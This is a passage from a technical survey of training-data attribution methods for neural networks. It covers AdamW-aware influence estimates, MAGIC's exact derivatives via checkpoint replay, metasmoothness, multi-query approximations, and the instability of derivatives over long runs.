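where D_t = 1/(√v̂_t + c) and S_t = m̂_t / (2√v̂_t (√v̂_t + c)²) are the sensitivities of the update to the two averages. In the first-step example, D Δm̂ and S Δv̂ are both −0.75, so they cancel and Δθ is zero, as it should be. (The appendix of the paper also gives a closed formula for the first change in θ, but that formula lacks the factors 1 − β_1 and 1 − β_2. The algorithm has them.)

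Stacking the three changes gives a vector x_t = (Δθ_t, Δm_{t−1}, Δv_{t−1}) with 3p entries, and the recursion becomes x_{t+1} = A_t x_t. A_t splits into a part that contains only weight decay and the fading of the averages, and a part that contains the Hessian. With the outer-product approximation for the Hessian, one backward pass computes the scores for all occurrences. It starts from W_T = (I, 0, 0), which picks out the parameters, and sets W_t = W_{t+1} A_t. The estimate for z is W_{s+1} x_{s+1}. The summary matrix W_t is p × 3p, so memory and computation are about three times those for SGD.

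Random projection no longer works, because D_t and S_t act on individual parameters, which a projection mixes together. Deng and colleagues instead keep only a random subset of the parameters. For language models, the subset has to be so small that scores from a single subset are noisy, so they average the scores from ten subsets.

The averages can also delay an effect. Liu and Li (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, use the same three-part state to study how one unusual mini-batch can cause a jump in the loss several steps later. A change in m alone does not affect the parameters at first. In a flat direction with β_1 = 0.9 and a constant learning rate, it moves them by a total of 1 unit after one step, 1.9 after two and 2.71 after three. Liu and Li show that such growth can occur even when the change eventually dies out. They also express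 the exact error of the linear estimate as a sum of contributions from the first step and each later one. In networks with ReLU units, which switch on and off, part of the error comes from units that switch in one run but not the other.

Simpler methods ignore this memory. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) treats the optimizer's history as fixed when it scores an example at a given step. Fan and colleagues do the same when they choose data for the next update. This is reasonable for a single step, but over a longer run it misses the part of an example's effect that passes through m and v.

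### Rank correlations with retraining

Deng and colleagues tested AdamW-influence by removing one occurrence of an example and retraining, for 200 examples in each MNIST setting and 50 in each language-model setting. They used Data Value Embedding, which assumes SGD, as the baseline. The step counts in the table follow from their dataset and batch sizes.

| Model and data | Steps | Learning rate | Spearman, AdamW-influence | Spearman, SGD formula |
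|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 78 | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | | 10⁻⁴ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 48 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 64 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

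Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every setting, including when the optimizer was SGD. On the small MNIST network trained with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the SGD formula had a correlation of 0.707 and AdamW-influence only 0.047. This is strong evidence that AdamW-influence's gains come from matching the optimizer and not from a general advantage of its larger state.

The percentage gains that Deng and colleagues emphasise are less informative. The largest, 500%, is an increase from 0.015 to 0.090, and both scores are too low to be useful.

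All of these runs were also very short. The Llama schedule had 100 warm-up steps, but 512 examples in batches of eight make only 64 steps, so the learning rate never reached its stated maximum. An AdamW step moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at most, so 78 steps at 10⁻⁵ move it by less than about 0.001. The high correlations at low learning rates therefore come from models that had hardly changed. GPT-2 at 10⁻⁴ is a more realistic test, but a correlation of 0.73 is unlikely in a run of thousands of steps at that rate.

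### Where the remaining error comes from

Deng and colleagues attribute the error to three sources: a mismatch between the formula and the actual training procedure, the first-order approximation, and numerical noise from hardware. They measured how much each contributed on the small MNIST network. Once the formula matched the optimizer, nearly all of the remaining error came from estimating the change in the parameters. Numerical noise and the linear approximation of the query added little.

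The optimizer mismatch made up a larger share of the error at low learning rates and for late occurrences. Yet at the lowest rate in the table, the SGD formula ranked examples on this network almost as well as AdamW-influence, probably because much of the formula's error there is in scale, which doesn't affect rank correlation.

The GPT-2 results suggest that a higher learning rate and more remaining steps, which both increase the first-order error, also reinforce each other. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the number of training texts, and so the run from 48 to 96 steps, lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.33. At 10⁻⁵, the same change lowered it only from 0.81 to 0.79. (These runs used longer texts than the one in the table.)

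To estimate the error for a particular example without retraining, Deng and colleagues derive a proxy. For parameter i, step t adds an error of about

η_t ( ‖Δθ_t‖² / √v̂_{t,i} + [H_t Δθ_t]_i² / v̂_{t,i} ).

The first term arises because the Hessian changes as the parameters move, which also happens in SGD. The second arises because v depends on squared gradients, so it is specific to optimizers like Adam. The proxy adds up these errors over the remaining steps and leaves out how later steps change them. For two small networks at two learning rates, the proxy's Spearman correlation with the true size of the error across 4,992 training images was 0.83 to 0.89.

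The proxy finds examples with large absolute errors well. Whether it identifies untrustworthy scores is less clear, because it grows with the size of the estimated effect, and examples with large effects naturally have large errors. A user would want to know the error relative to the effect, which these correlations don't measure. The proxy also requires Δθ_t at every step, but the backward recurrence gives only the final change, so computing the proxy for every example takes a forward pass for each one.

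### Choosing training data with a short look-ahead

If estimates are most accurate over a few steps, they may be more useful for choosing data during training than for explaining the finished model. At each step, Deng and colleagues draw a set of candidates, estimate how much leaving each one out would raise the validation loss K steps later, and train on the candidates with the highest scores. With K = 0, the score covers only the immediate update. At the other extreme, offline selection scores all examples over a completed run and then retrains from scratch on the highest-scoring ones.

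A larger K captures more of an example's later effects but also adds more approximation error. For the small MNIST network, the best of the four K values tested was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. This fits the error analysis, but 25 was the largest of the four, so the best K at 10⁻⁴ could be higher.

They also fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu3, a collection of instructions and responses, with K = 2. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) on a question-answering test, so lower is better.

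| Selection method | Keeping 50% of candidates | Keeping 80% |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.15 | 2.18 |
| SGD formula, during training | 2.03 | 2.06 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.96 | 1.94 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.89 | 1.93 |

Using the right optimizer improved selection during training in both columns. The advantage of selection during training over offline selection is less certain. When 80% of candidates are kept, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Even where the difference is larger, approximation error may not be the cause, because selection during training can also adapt to what the model has already learned, while offline selection fixes one subset in advance. The comparison also omits random selection, so it ranks these methods without measuring how much any of them helps.

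### Adding up scores when an example recurs

Both methods score each occurrence of a training example separately. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* argues that this is right when a model's behaviour shapes its later data, because the same content can have different effects at different times. But someone who wants to delete an example from an ordinary dataset needs its total effect, and the obvious estimate is the sum of the vectors for all its occurrences.

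That sum leaves out the interaction between occurrences, which the correction by Shi and colleagues restores. With the outer-product approximation, the missing term for two occurrences at steps s < t is the later vector e_t(z) multiplied by the inner product of g_t(z) with the shift that omitting z at step s has caused by step t. This inner product is usually positive, so the plain sum tends to be too small.

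Shi and colleagues added their correction to Data Value Embedding and compared the results with retraining on MNIST, averaging over five seeds. The table gives Kendall correlations.

| Epochs | TracIn | Data Value Embedding | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 32 | −0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The correction helped each time, but its benefit didn't grow steadily with the number of epochs. Carrying effects through later steps mattered far more in long training than in short training. TracIn, which doesn't do this, was slightly better than the uncorrected vectors after 4 epochs and useless after 32.

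For AdamW, the missing interaction also includes the effect on v. Removing an example at every occurrence changes v each time, which alters how far later steps move the parameters. The three-epoch GPT-2 tests don't measure how much this matters, since they removed only one occurrence at a time. Shi and colleagues tested their correction on a simpler Adam-based score in a four-epoch run on MNIST. With or without the correction, the overlap between the predicted and true top 10% of examples was 0.039, below the roughly 0.05 expected for two random lists of that length.

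## MAGIC and exact derivatives by replaying training

SOURCE, Data Value Embedding and AdamW-influence simplify the Hessian to save computation. MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom published in April 2025, instead computes exactly, apart from rounding error, the derivative of a query with respect to every example's weight. It reruns parts of training to avoid storing every state, but each query needs its own backward pass through the whole run.

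### One weight for all of an example's occurrences

MAGIC gives each example i a single weight w_i, which multiplies its loss at every step where it occurs. (In the earlier notation, w_i is 1 + ε.) Training is then a chain of updates

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, g_t), where g_t = Σ w_i ∇ℓ(z_i, θ_t), with the sum over the examples in mini-batch t.

The state s_t holds the parameters and any running averages that the optimizer keeps.

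As in SGD-influence, the backward pass goes through the training steps from last to first. At each step, the program uses automatic differentiation, the standard software technique for computing gradients, to find the query's derivatives with respect to the example weights used in that step and the state before it. It adds the first to the examples' scores and carries the second back to the preceding step.

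In a 12-epoch run, an example's weight enters the calculation at 12 steps. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to that weight is the sum of the contributions from those steps. The backward pass adds these up as it runs, so it keeps one number per example instead of one vector per occurrence.

The backward step for SGD with momentum is short enough to write out. Suppose the update is m_{t+1} = βm_t + g_t and θ_{t+1} = θ_t − ηm_{t+1}. Let a and b be the derivatives of the query with respect to θ and m after the step, and let H_t be the Hessian of the mini-batch's summed loss. Then:

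1. Compute c = b − ηa, the derivative of the query with respect to g_t.
2. Add ∇ℓ(z_i, θ_t)ᵀc to the score of each example in the mini-batch.
3. Replace a with a + H_t c, and b with βc.

Without momentum, b is always zero and c is −ηa, so the third line replaces a with (I − ηH_t)a. This is the backward pass of Hara and colleagues, with the opposite sign because the weight goes up instead of down. For plain SGD, MAGIC and SGD-influence therefore compute the same derivative. In the two-example run with A's target at 2, both give a slope of 0.5. Both leave out the interaction between occurrences of the same example, which Shi and colleagues restore.

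MAGIC works with any optimizer whose update is smooth, because automatic differentiation handles the running averages that Deng and colleagues had to work through by hand. It also scales further. Recomputing states makes long runs feasible, and Ilyas and Engstrom apply the method to a language model with two billion parameters.

A weight can also apply to a group of examples. *GUILD* uses MAGIC with one weight per robot demonstration, and each demonstration supplies many training pairs of situation and action. The query has to be differentiable, so *GUILD* uses the loss on demonstrations from the target setting instead of the robot's success rate.

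### Running training in reverse

A backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and storing all of them takes terabytes for a long run. Maclaurin and colleagues avoided this in 2015 by reversing training itself, an approach known as reversible learning. Their version of SGD with momentum keeps a velocity v alongside the parameters:

v_{t+1} = γv_t − (1 − γ)∇ℓ(θ_t), θ_{t+1} = θ_t + αv_{t+1}.

Subtracting αv_{t+1} from θ_{t+1} recovers θ_t. The program can then compute the gradient at θ_t, add (1 − γ) times that gradient to v_{t+1}, and divide the sum by γ to recover v_t. In exact arithmetic, repeating these steps retraces the whole run from the final state alone.

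On a real computer it fails badly, because each multiplication by γ discards some digits of the velocity and each division by γ on the way back enlarges the resulting error. With γ = 0.9, going back 100 steps multiplies an error by about 38,000. Maclaurin and colleagues solved this by using integer arithmetic and storing only the discarded information, which averages log₂(1/γ) bits per parameter per step. At γ = 0.9 this is 0.15 bits, about 200 times less than a 32-bit number. For the earlier example of a 30,000-step run with 10⁸ parameters, this would reduce storage from 12 TB to about 57 GB.

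Reversible learning doesn't work for plain SGD, which has no velocity to reverse. It also needs number formats that current large-scale training doesn't support, according to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). Franceschi and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that the backward calculation doesn't require reversible training, so the remaining problem was how to recover the earlier training states.

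Maclaurin and colleagues also considered saving occasional checkpoints and rerunning the steps in between, but thought this would take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps. Engstrom and colleagues made checkpointing practical by applying it recursively.

### The checkpoint tree in REPLAY

The REPLAY algorithm divides the training run into k segments and saves only the first state of each. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state and divides it into k smaller segments in the same way, repeating this until a segment contains just k consecutive states. It differentiates through those steps, deletes the states it no longer needs and moves on to the segment before. The saved states form a tree in which each node has k branches.

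Suppose that k = 3 and training takes 8 steps, from state s_0 to s_8. Step t leads from s_t to s_{t+1}.

| Stage | Steps run forwards | States in storage | Steps differentiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 5 | s_0, s_3, s_6 | none |
| 2 | 6 and 7 | s_0, s_3, s_6, s_7, s_8 | 7, 6 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | s_0, s_3, s_4, s_5 | 5, 4, 3 |
| 4 | 0 and 1 | s_0, s_1, s_2 | 2, 1, 0 |

The first two stages together make up an ordinary training run. The other two rerun four steps, which brings the total to 12 forward steps instead of 8. The program never stores more than five states at once, compared with nine if it kept them all.

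With L levels, REPLAY stores at most L(k − 1) + 1 states, and its forward steps add up to about L(1 − 1/k) training runs, including the original one. (Engstrom and colleagues give the simpler bounds of k log_k T states and 1 + log_k T runs.) For the 30,000-step run with 10⁸ parameters, the user could choose among the following:

| Segments per level, k | Levels | States stored | Storage | Forward computation, in training runs |
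|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 6.4 GB | about 7.5 |
| 32 | 3 | 94 | 38 GB | about 3 |
| 174 | 2 | 347 | 139 GB | about 2 |
| Store every state | none | 30,001 | 12 TB | 1 |

These figures are for plain SGD. Adam's state is three times as large, so it needs three times as much storage. Even so, one extra training run's worth of computation reduces storage by a factor of almost 90.

Replaying works only if training is deterministic, because each rerun has to reproduce the original states. This requires fixing the data order, any random changes to the images and all other sources of randomness.

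The backward part of the calculation adds more computation, because differentiating through a training step means differentiating through a gradient calculation, which takes two to three times as many operations as calculating the gradient. Engstrom and colleagues' implementation also needs 32-bit or similar arithmetic and can't use the specialised software that speeds up ordinary training. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, one query takes three to five times as long as training the model. *Bergson*, a library by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), contains the first open-source implementation of MAGIC and also implements SOURCE.

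### Metasmoothness

An exact derivative can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training procedures, the derivatives were often infinite and generally didn't help with optimization. They attribute this to the problem noted earlier, that the derivative can change wildly with small changes to the training set-up.

They call a training procedure metasmooth if the slope changes slowly. Let f(w) be the query's value after training with weights w, let v be a direction in which to change them, and let h be a small step. The metasmoothness of f at w is

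S = |f(w + 2hv) − 2f(w + hv) + f(w)| / h²,

and lower values mean a smoother f. This compares the slope between the first two points with the slope between the last two, so it takes three training runs and no derivatives. In the two-example run, the final parameter is 0.625 + 0.5ε − 0.125ε² when A has the weight 1 + ε. This gives S = 0.25 for any h. The error in predicting A's removal from the derivative is 0.125, exactly half of S, because both come from the ε² term.

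Whether a particular value of S is good for a neural network is hard to judge, and the value depends on the query. Engstrom and colleagues therefore also define an empirical version that uses the final parameters from the same three runs. They score each parameter 1 if it moved in the same direction from the first run to the second as from the second to the third, and −1 if the directions differed. They then average the scores over all parameters, weighting each score by the distance between that parameter's final values in the first and third runs.

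The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher is now better. If training were so erratic that the three runs ended at unrelated points, the weighted score would be about 0, whereas an unweighted average would be about −⅓. The score doesn't account for how much the slope changes. A parameter that moves by 1 and then by 0.1 counts as perfect agreement, even though using the first move to predict the second would be very inaccurate.

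Standard training of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 did poorly on this measure. Engstrom and colleagues tried a fixed list of modifications and kept the combination with the best score. The changes that they and Ilyas and Engstrom use include:

- a wider network and a suitable batch size;
- batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's values across the mini-batch, placed before the activation function instead of after it;
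- scaling down the output of the last layer, for example by a factor of 10;
- average pooling, or a smoothed maximum, instead of max pooling;
- for Adam, a small constant ε_root added inside the square root in the update;
- a suitable peak learning rate, since in the Gemma-2B fine-tuning described below, much higher and much lower rates were both less smooth.

Some of these remove points where the derivative jumps or is infinite. Max pooling passes on the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change in the parameters can switch which value that is and make the derivative jump. Adam divides by √v, whose derivative, 1/(2√v), is infinite for a parameter that has not yet had any gradient. Adding ε_root = 10⁻⁸ inside the square root limits this derivative to at most 5,000.

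Metasmooth training procedures were slightly less accurate than the best standard ones, but the metasmoothness score predicted how useful the derivatives were. The smoother the procedure, the more Engstrom and colleagues could raise the validation loss by following metagradients.

Ilyas and Engstrom describe a simpler remedy of training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out every occurrence of a training example during those steps. This omission could be serious for a model trained from scratch, since Wang and colleagues found the highest influence scores of their Pythia run near its start.

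Because MAGIC needs metasmoothness, it works best on a model trained with metasmoothness in mind. For an ordinary finished model, the user can attribute a smoothed version of the training run and hope that the same examples matter. A poisoning experiment suggests that this is partly true. Engstrom and colleagues used metagradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images to make the model as inaccurate as possible. The altered images lowered the accuracy of the metasmooth procedure from 92% to 78% and that of a standard procedure from 92.8% to 82.6%, so much of the damage carried over. This doesn't show that individual scores would carry over equally well. Lee and colleagues also found that the derivative can still overflow, so smoothness may not be enough for long runs.

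### Tests against retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC with the fixed-seed version of the LDS described earlier. Chen and colleagues ran similar tests of the exact derivative in September 2026, retraining 300 models for each removal fraction.

| Model and data | Source | Training examples | Epochs | LDS with 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and Engstrom | 50,000 | 12 | 0.96 |
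| GPT-2, WikiText | Ilyas and Engstrom | 4,608 | 4 | near 1 |
| Gemma-2B, instructions | Ilyas and Engstrom | about 300,000 | probably 1 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Chen and colleagues | 50,000 | 20 | 0.91 |
| GPT-2-style model, TinyStories | Chen and colleagues | 2,048 | 2 | 0.995 |

These scores are far higher than those of the approximate methods in earlier sections. In Ilyas and Engstrom's CIFAR-10 test, TRAK and the influence function with EK-FAC reached at most 0.25, and on Gemma-2B both did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes in loss almost exactly, while the other methods' predictions were so far off in scale that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to show them on the same plot.

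The comparison favours MAGIC by measuring effects in a single run. TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the data order of a particular run, and TRAK typically averages over several models, so they are better suited to predicting average effects. Part of the gap between 0.25 and 0.96 therefore comes from the choice of target, but the scores don't show how much.

The two CIFAR-10 results are the most relevant to repeated examples because those runs use each image 12 or 20 times, and removing an image removes all of its occurrences. Ilyas and Engstrom don't give the number of epochs for Gemma-2B, but they took the set-up from Engstrom and colleagues, who used one epoch, and so each example once, when training on all the data. The Gemma-2B test also uses LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains only a small set of added parameters. The high CIFAR-10 scores suggest that the missing interaction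 between an image's own occurrences matters little there, which makes sense because each of the 50,000 images contributes only a small part of the total curvature.

Accuracy falls as the amount of removed data grows. In Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, MAGIC was nearly perfect with 1% removed and noticeably worse with 20% removed. Chen and colleagues' LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5%. On TinyStories it stayed at about 0.996, but this was an easy case because fine-tuning lasted 256 steps at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, so no parameter could move much more than about 0.001.

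The decline is expected, because the derivative leaves out the quadratic part of the effect, which quadruples when the change in the examples' weights doubles. In the two-example run, the error is 0.031 when A's weight is halved and 0.125 when A is removed. Computing the derivative more precisely can't reduce this error.

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proposes keeping the higher-order terms. The idea is to run training with a polynomial in place of each number. Suppose that A has the weight 1 − z in the two-example run and the program keeps terms up to z². The parameter then goes through these values:

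0, 1 − z, 0.5 − 0.5z, 1.25 − z − 0.25z², 0.625 − 0.5z − 0.125z².

Setting z = 1 in the last polynomial gives 0, the correct result without A. Keeping only the first-order part would give 0.125.

With many examples, a separate polynomial calculation for each one would take too long. Gunn instead changes all the examples' weights at once in a random direction, repeats this for many directions, and combines the results to estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples. Halving the error takes roughly four times as much computation and storage. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly enough, and so far Gunn has checked this only in small experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model.

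Gunn also points out that random subsets may not represent the removals people care about most, such as all of one artist's work. Related examples interact more than random ones do, so MAGIC's scores on random subsets probably overstate its accuracy for such groups.

Engstrom and colleagues used REPLAY to choose training data. They weighted examples at only one late step, such as 150 steps before the end of a fine-tuning run, so the derivative measures the effect of adding a little of each example at that step. They used it to estimate the effect of adding another copy of the example throughout training, and recomputed the derivative after each change to the dataset. Training Gemma-2B on the chosen data gave 36.7% accuracy on a reasoning benchmark and 42.5% on MMLU, compared with 35.2% and 41.2% for training on all the data. These modest gains show that even a derivative for one late occurrence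 can guide data selection.

### Predicting a single run

Ilyas and Engstrom call their task single-model attribution, because it concerns the model that one particular run produced. A formula sums up their case for fixing the seed. Let f be the query's value after retraining on a changed dataset and f̂ the prediction. Averaged over random seeds,

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

A better method can reduce only the first part. Fixing the seed removes the second, so a perfect prediction becomes possible.

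In the first one-parameter model, where A's target is 4, the final value depends on the batch order. Someone who knows the order can calculate that value exactly, while someone who doesn't can do no better than predict the mean, 1.875, which has a root mean square error of about 0.52.

Scores computed with a fixed seed don't show which examples would matter if the model were trained on the same data again with a different seed. Someone cleaning a dataset before the next run needs to know this. Lee and colleagues found near-zero correlations between runs, which suggests that the scores from one run may be of little help. Even the lists of the 5% most influential blocks overlapped barely more than they would by chance.

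The fixed seed also makes the comparison somewhat artificial. If an example had never been in the dataset, the training program would have shuffled a shorter list and formed different mini-batches throughout training. The retraining test removes the example from its mini-batches and keeps everything else in place. This isolates the example's effect, but the resulting model isn't the one the developers would have trained without that example.

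Estimating the average effect by averaging MAGIC's scores over seeds would take a lot of computation. With 50 queries and 10 seeds, it would take 500 replays, or as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs.

### Many queries from fewer replays

MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100 GPU for a single query on CIFAR-10, and Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower. However, MAGIC's running time grows in proportion to the number of queries, while TRAK and EK-FAC take about the same time for any number. MAGIC therefore loses its advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries, and would take about 125 hours for 500.

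Chen and colleagues introduced two methods, MAGE and SPELL, to reduce this computation. Both replay training for B weighted sums of the k queries' gradients, with B smaller than k, and use the results to estimate all k rows of the matrix of example-query effects.

Suppose that there are three training examples and two queries, whose true scores are (2, 0, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Replaying the sum of the two queries returns u = (4, 0, 0). If we estimate each query's scores by a multiple of u, the best estimate is their projection onto u, which is their inner product with u, divided by 16 (the squared length of u), times u. Both inner products are 8, so both estimates are (2, 0, 0). This recovers the part that the two queries share but misses their scores for the third example, which a second replay, of the difference between the queries, would recover.

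A forward pass can compute the inner products without the unknown rows, an idea that Chen and colleagues credit to Gunn. The program changes all the example weights at once, in proportion to u, and carries the resulting change in the parameters through training. The inner product of the final parameter change with each query's gradient gives the number needed for that query. One forward pass is enough for all queries, so each measurement takes one replay and one forward pass.

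MAGE and SPELL differ in which sums they replay. MAGE is designed to minimise the total squared error over the whole score matrix. It takes the coefficients of successive sums from the leading eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between query gradients. These sums cover the directions that contribute most to the query gradients, on the assumption that queries with similar gradients also have similar scores.

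This concentrates on queries with large effects, and effect sizes vary enormously. On CIFAR-10, the rows' lengths span more than eight orders of magnitude, and the top quarter of the queries account for 99.2% of the total squared length. MAGE can therefore have a tiny overall error even if its estimates for most queries are poor. The LDS counts every query equally, so SPELL first divides each query by an estimate of its row's length. It bases the estimate on the replays so far, with a lower limit so that one badly underestimated query can't dominate the next sum. SPELL follows MAGE for the first 10% of its replays or the first 10, whichever is more.

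The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The simpler alternatives in both rows use the same projection and forward passes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 50 replays | CIFAR-10, 100 replays | TinyStories, 50 replays | TinyStories, 100 replays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random sums of queries | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
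| Individual queries | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

The exact derivative, which takes 500 replays, scores 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.995 on TinyStories. With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reaches a little under 40% of the exact score in both settings. Replaying 50 CIFAR-10 queries individually should give those 50 an LDS of about 0.91, so the other 450 would average only about 0.15. Most queries evidently depend on the training data in ways that a few replays of other queries can't capture.

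MAGE has the lower error over the whole matrix, which is the objective it was designed for. With 50 replays on CIFAR-10, that error is 49% of the matrix's size, compared with 84% for SPELL. The difference in emphasis is clearest with 1,000 CIFAR-10 queries and 500 replays. MAGE's LDS is 0.92 for the quarter of queries with the largest effects, the same as the exact derivative's, but only 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest. SPELL's is 0.76 for the first group and 0.59 for the second. A user can tell in advance which queries belong to which group, because in both settings ranking the queries by gradient length gave almost the same order as ranking them by the length of their rows.

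Even 50 replays take as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs, not counting the forward passes. Chen and colleagues compare SPELL only with other ways of choosing what to replay. Without a comparison with EK-FAC or SOURCE on the same retrained models, it isn't clear that an LDS of 0.34 justifies that much computation. For a handful of important queries, replaying training separately for each one is the better use of that computation.

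## A test on language models learning arithmetic

The language-model tests of MAGIC in the previous section all involved fine-tuning a pretrained model. Lee and colleagues applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch over tens of thousands of steps. The derivative over the whole run overflowed, and a stabilised version was poor at predicting the effect of removing data. But derivatives over 100 steps predicted this effect very well.

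### The models and their data

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters. Half of the training text for the main 152M model came from the web and half was arithmetic in four formats, which they call families:

- Worked examples state a problem and then give the result of each step.
- Primitive facts are separate operations, such as 88 × 2 = 176.
- Verbal procedures describe each step in English.
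- Code traces write each step as a line of a program.

Some training problems require multiplying and then adding, but none require adding and then multiplying. The test has 200 add-then-multiply problems, written in the format of the worked examples. Models trained only on web text solved none of them, so the skill must come from the arithmetic data. With that data, the 86M reference model solved 189 and the main 152M model solved all 200.

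For attribution, each training example is a block of 512 tokens, and the query is the loss on the solutions to held-out problems. Both runs made a single pass through their data, so each block occurred once. The interaction between occurrences that Shi and colleagues correct for is therefore zero and can't explain any errors in the full-run scores.

### Growth and overflow over the full run

In the 86M run, the vector that MAGIC carries backwards through training grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Over 30,518 steps, these two rates compound to

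1.004³⁰⁵¹⁸ ≈ 10⁵³ and 1.005³⁰⁵¹⁸ ≈ 10⁶⁶,

while the largest 32-bit number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A vector that started with length 1 would pass this limit after about 18,000 to 22,000 backward steps, leaving the first 27% to 42% of training without finite scores. In the actual calculation, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. That is close to the estimate, given that the starting length and the intermediate results also affect when the overflow happens.

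The largest finite score was 5.5 × 10³⁰, which, taken literally, means that removing one block of text would change the loss by that amount. A model that guesses uniformly at random among the 276 tokens in the 152M model's vocabulary has a loss of only 5.6. Using 64-bit numbers, which go up to about 10³⁰⁸, would prevent the overflow, but the predicted changes in loss would be just as implausible.

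Lee and colleagues then limited the size of the vector during the backward pass, which leaves the training run unchanged. All the scores became finite, but the LDS was only 0.217 with one seed and 0.168 with another. Each figure comes from 12 retrained subsets, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere between roughly −0.4 and 0.7. The clipped scores are clearly worse than the short-run scores below, but the test is too small to show that they contain no information.

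With clipping, the scores are also no longer the exact derivative, so their poor LDS isn't a direct test of that derivative. If clipping shrinks the whole vector by a common factor, blocks in the same step keep their ranking, but blocks from earlier steps lose weight relative to later ones.

Lee and colleagues also tried changing the training procedure, but no setting they tried produced both a model that could do arithmetic and stable scores for the full run. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁴ or more inside the square root in Adam's update makes training smoother, but it left the 86M model unable to solve any test problems. The model could still do arithmetic when they clipped the gradients or replaced AdamW with an optimizer called Muon, but the scores didn't stay stable.

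### Why a finite derivative can still be wrong

A derivative describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, so when training amplifies small changes, removing even one block can be too large a change for the derivative to predict accurately. Consider a model with one parameter θ and the loss ¼(1 − θ²)², which has minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0. Training starts at 0, where the gradient is zero, so θ never moves. The curvature there is −1, so with a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies a tiny shift in θ by 1.1. The table shows what happens if an example shifts θ by 0.01 before the first step.

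| Steps | Derivative of the final θ | Predicted final shift | Actual final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 117 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 13,781 | 138 | 1.00 |

The derivative is finite and exact in every row. It fails as a prediction because the shifted run stops at the minimum at 1, while the derivative extrapolates as if the run stayed near the ridge and kept speeding up. The ranking also fails, because a shift of 0.02 also ends at 1.00 after 100 steps, so two examples whose scores differ by a factor of two have the same effect.

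Real networks behave somewhat like this. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of an image classifier, slightly shifted one copy's parameters, and trained both on identical mini-batches. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to lead the copies to different solutions, with a region of higher loss on the straight line between them. The same shifts had much less effect when applied 0.5% of the way through training. The distance between the copies did not show the exponential growth that a linear approximation predicts, and it followed nearly the same curve for shifts of very different sizes. The last row of the table shows the same pattern, where doubling the shift does not change the outcome.

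*New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ early in training can clearly change the final network. Full-run attribution has to track the effects of the earliest blocks through this sensitive phase, whereas fine-tuning usually starts well after it. Kwok and colleagues found fine-tuned image classifiers far more stable than ones trained from scratch, which may be one reason MAGIC has done so well on fine-tuning. But more pretraining sometimes made the language model BERT less stable during fine-tuning.

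Earlier work by Belrose and Scherlis suggests that the growth comes from a minority of the singular values of the product of update matrices. The backward pass applies the transpose of this product to the query's gradient, which can multiply the gradient's length by at most the largest singular value. If the measured growth rate held throughout the 86M run, that value must have been at least 10⁵³. In Belrose and Scherlis's tiny digit classifier, only about a tenth of the singular values were above 1. Most were very close to 1, both there and in a network with 61,706 parameters trained with Adam for three epochs.

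Amplification can matter a lot even if it affects only a minority of directions. When Belrose and Scherlis let the digit classifier move only along its roughly 1,000 most amplified directions, it learned about as well as in normal training. It could hardly learn when restricted to directions that training leaves unchanged, unless they allowed about 4,000 of them. Training examples evidently push the model along the amplified directions, where the derivative also becomes inaccurate after smaller shifts than in other directions.

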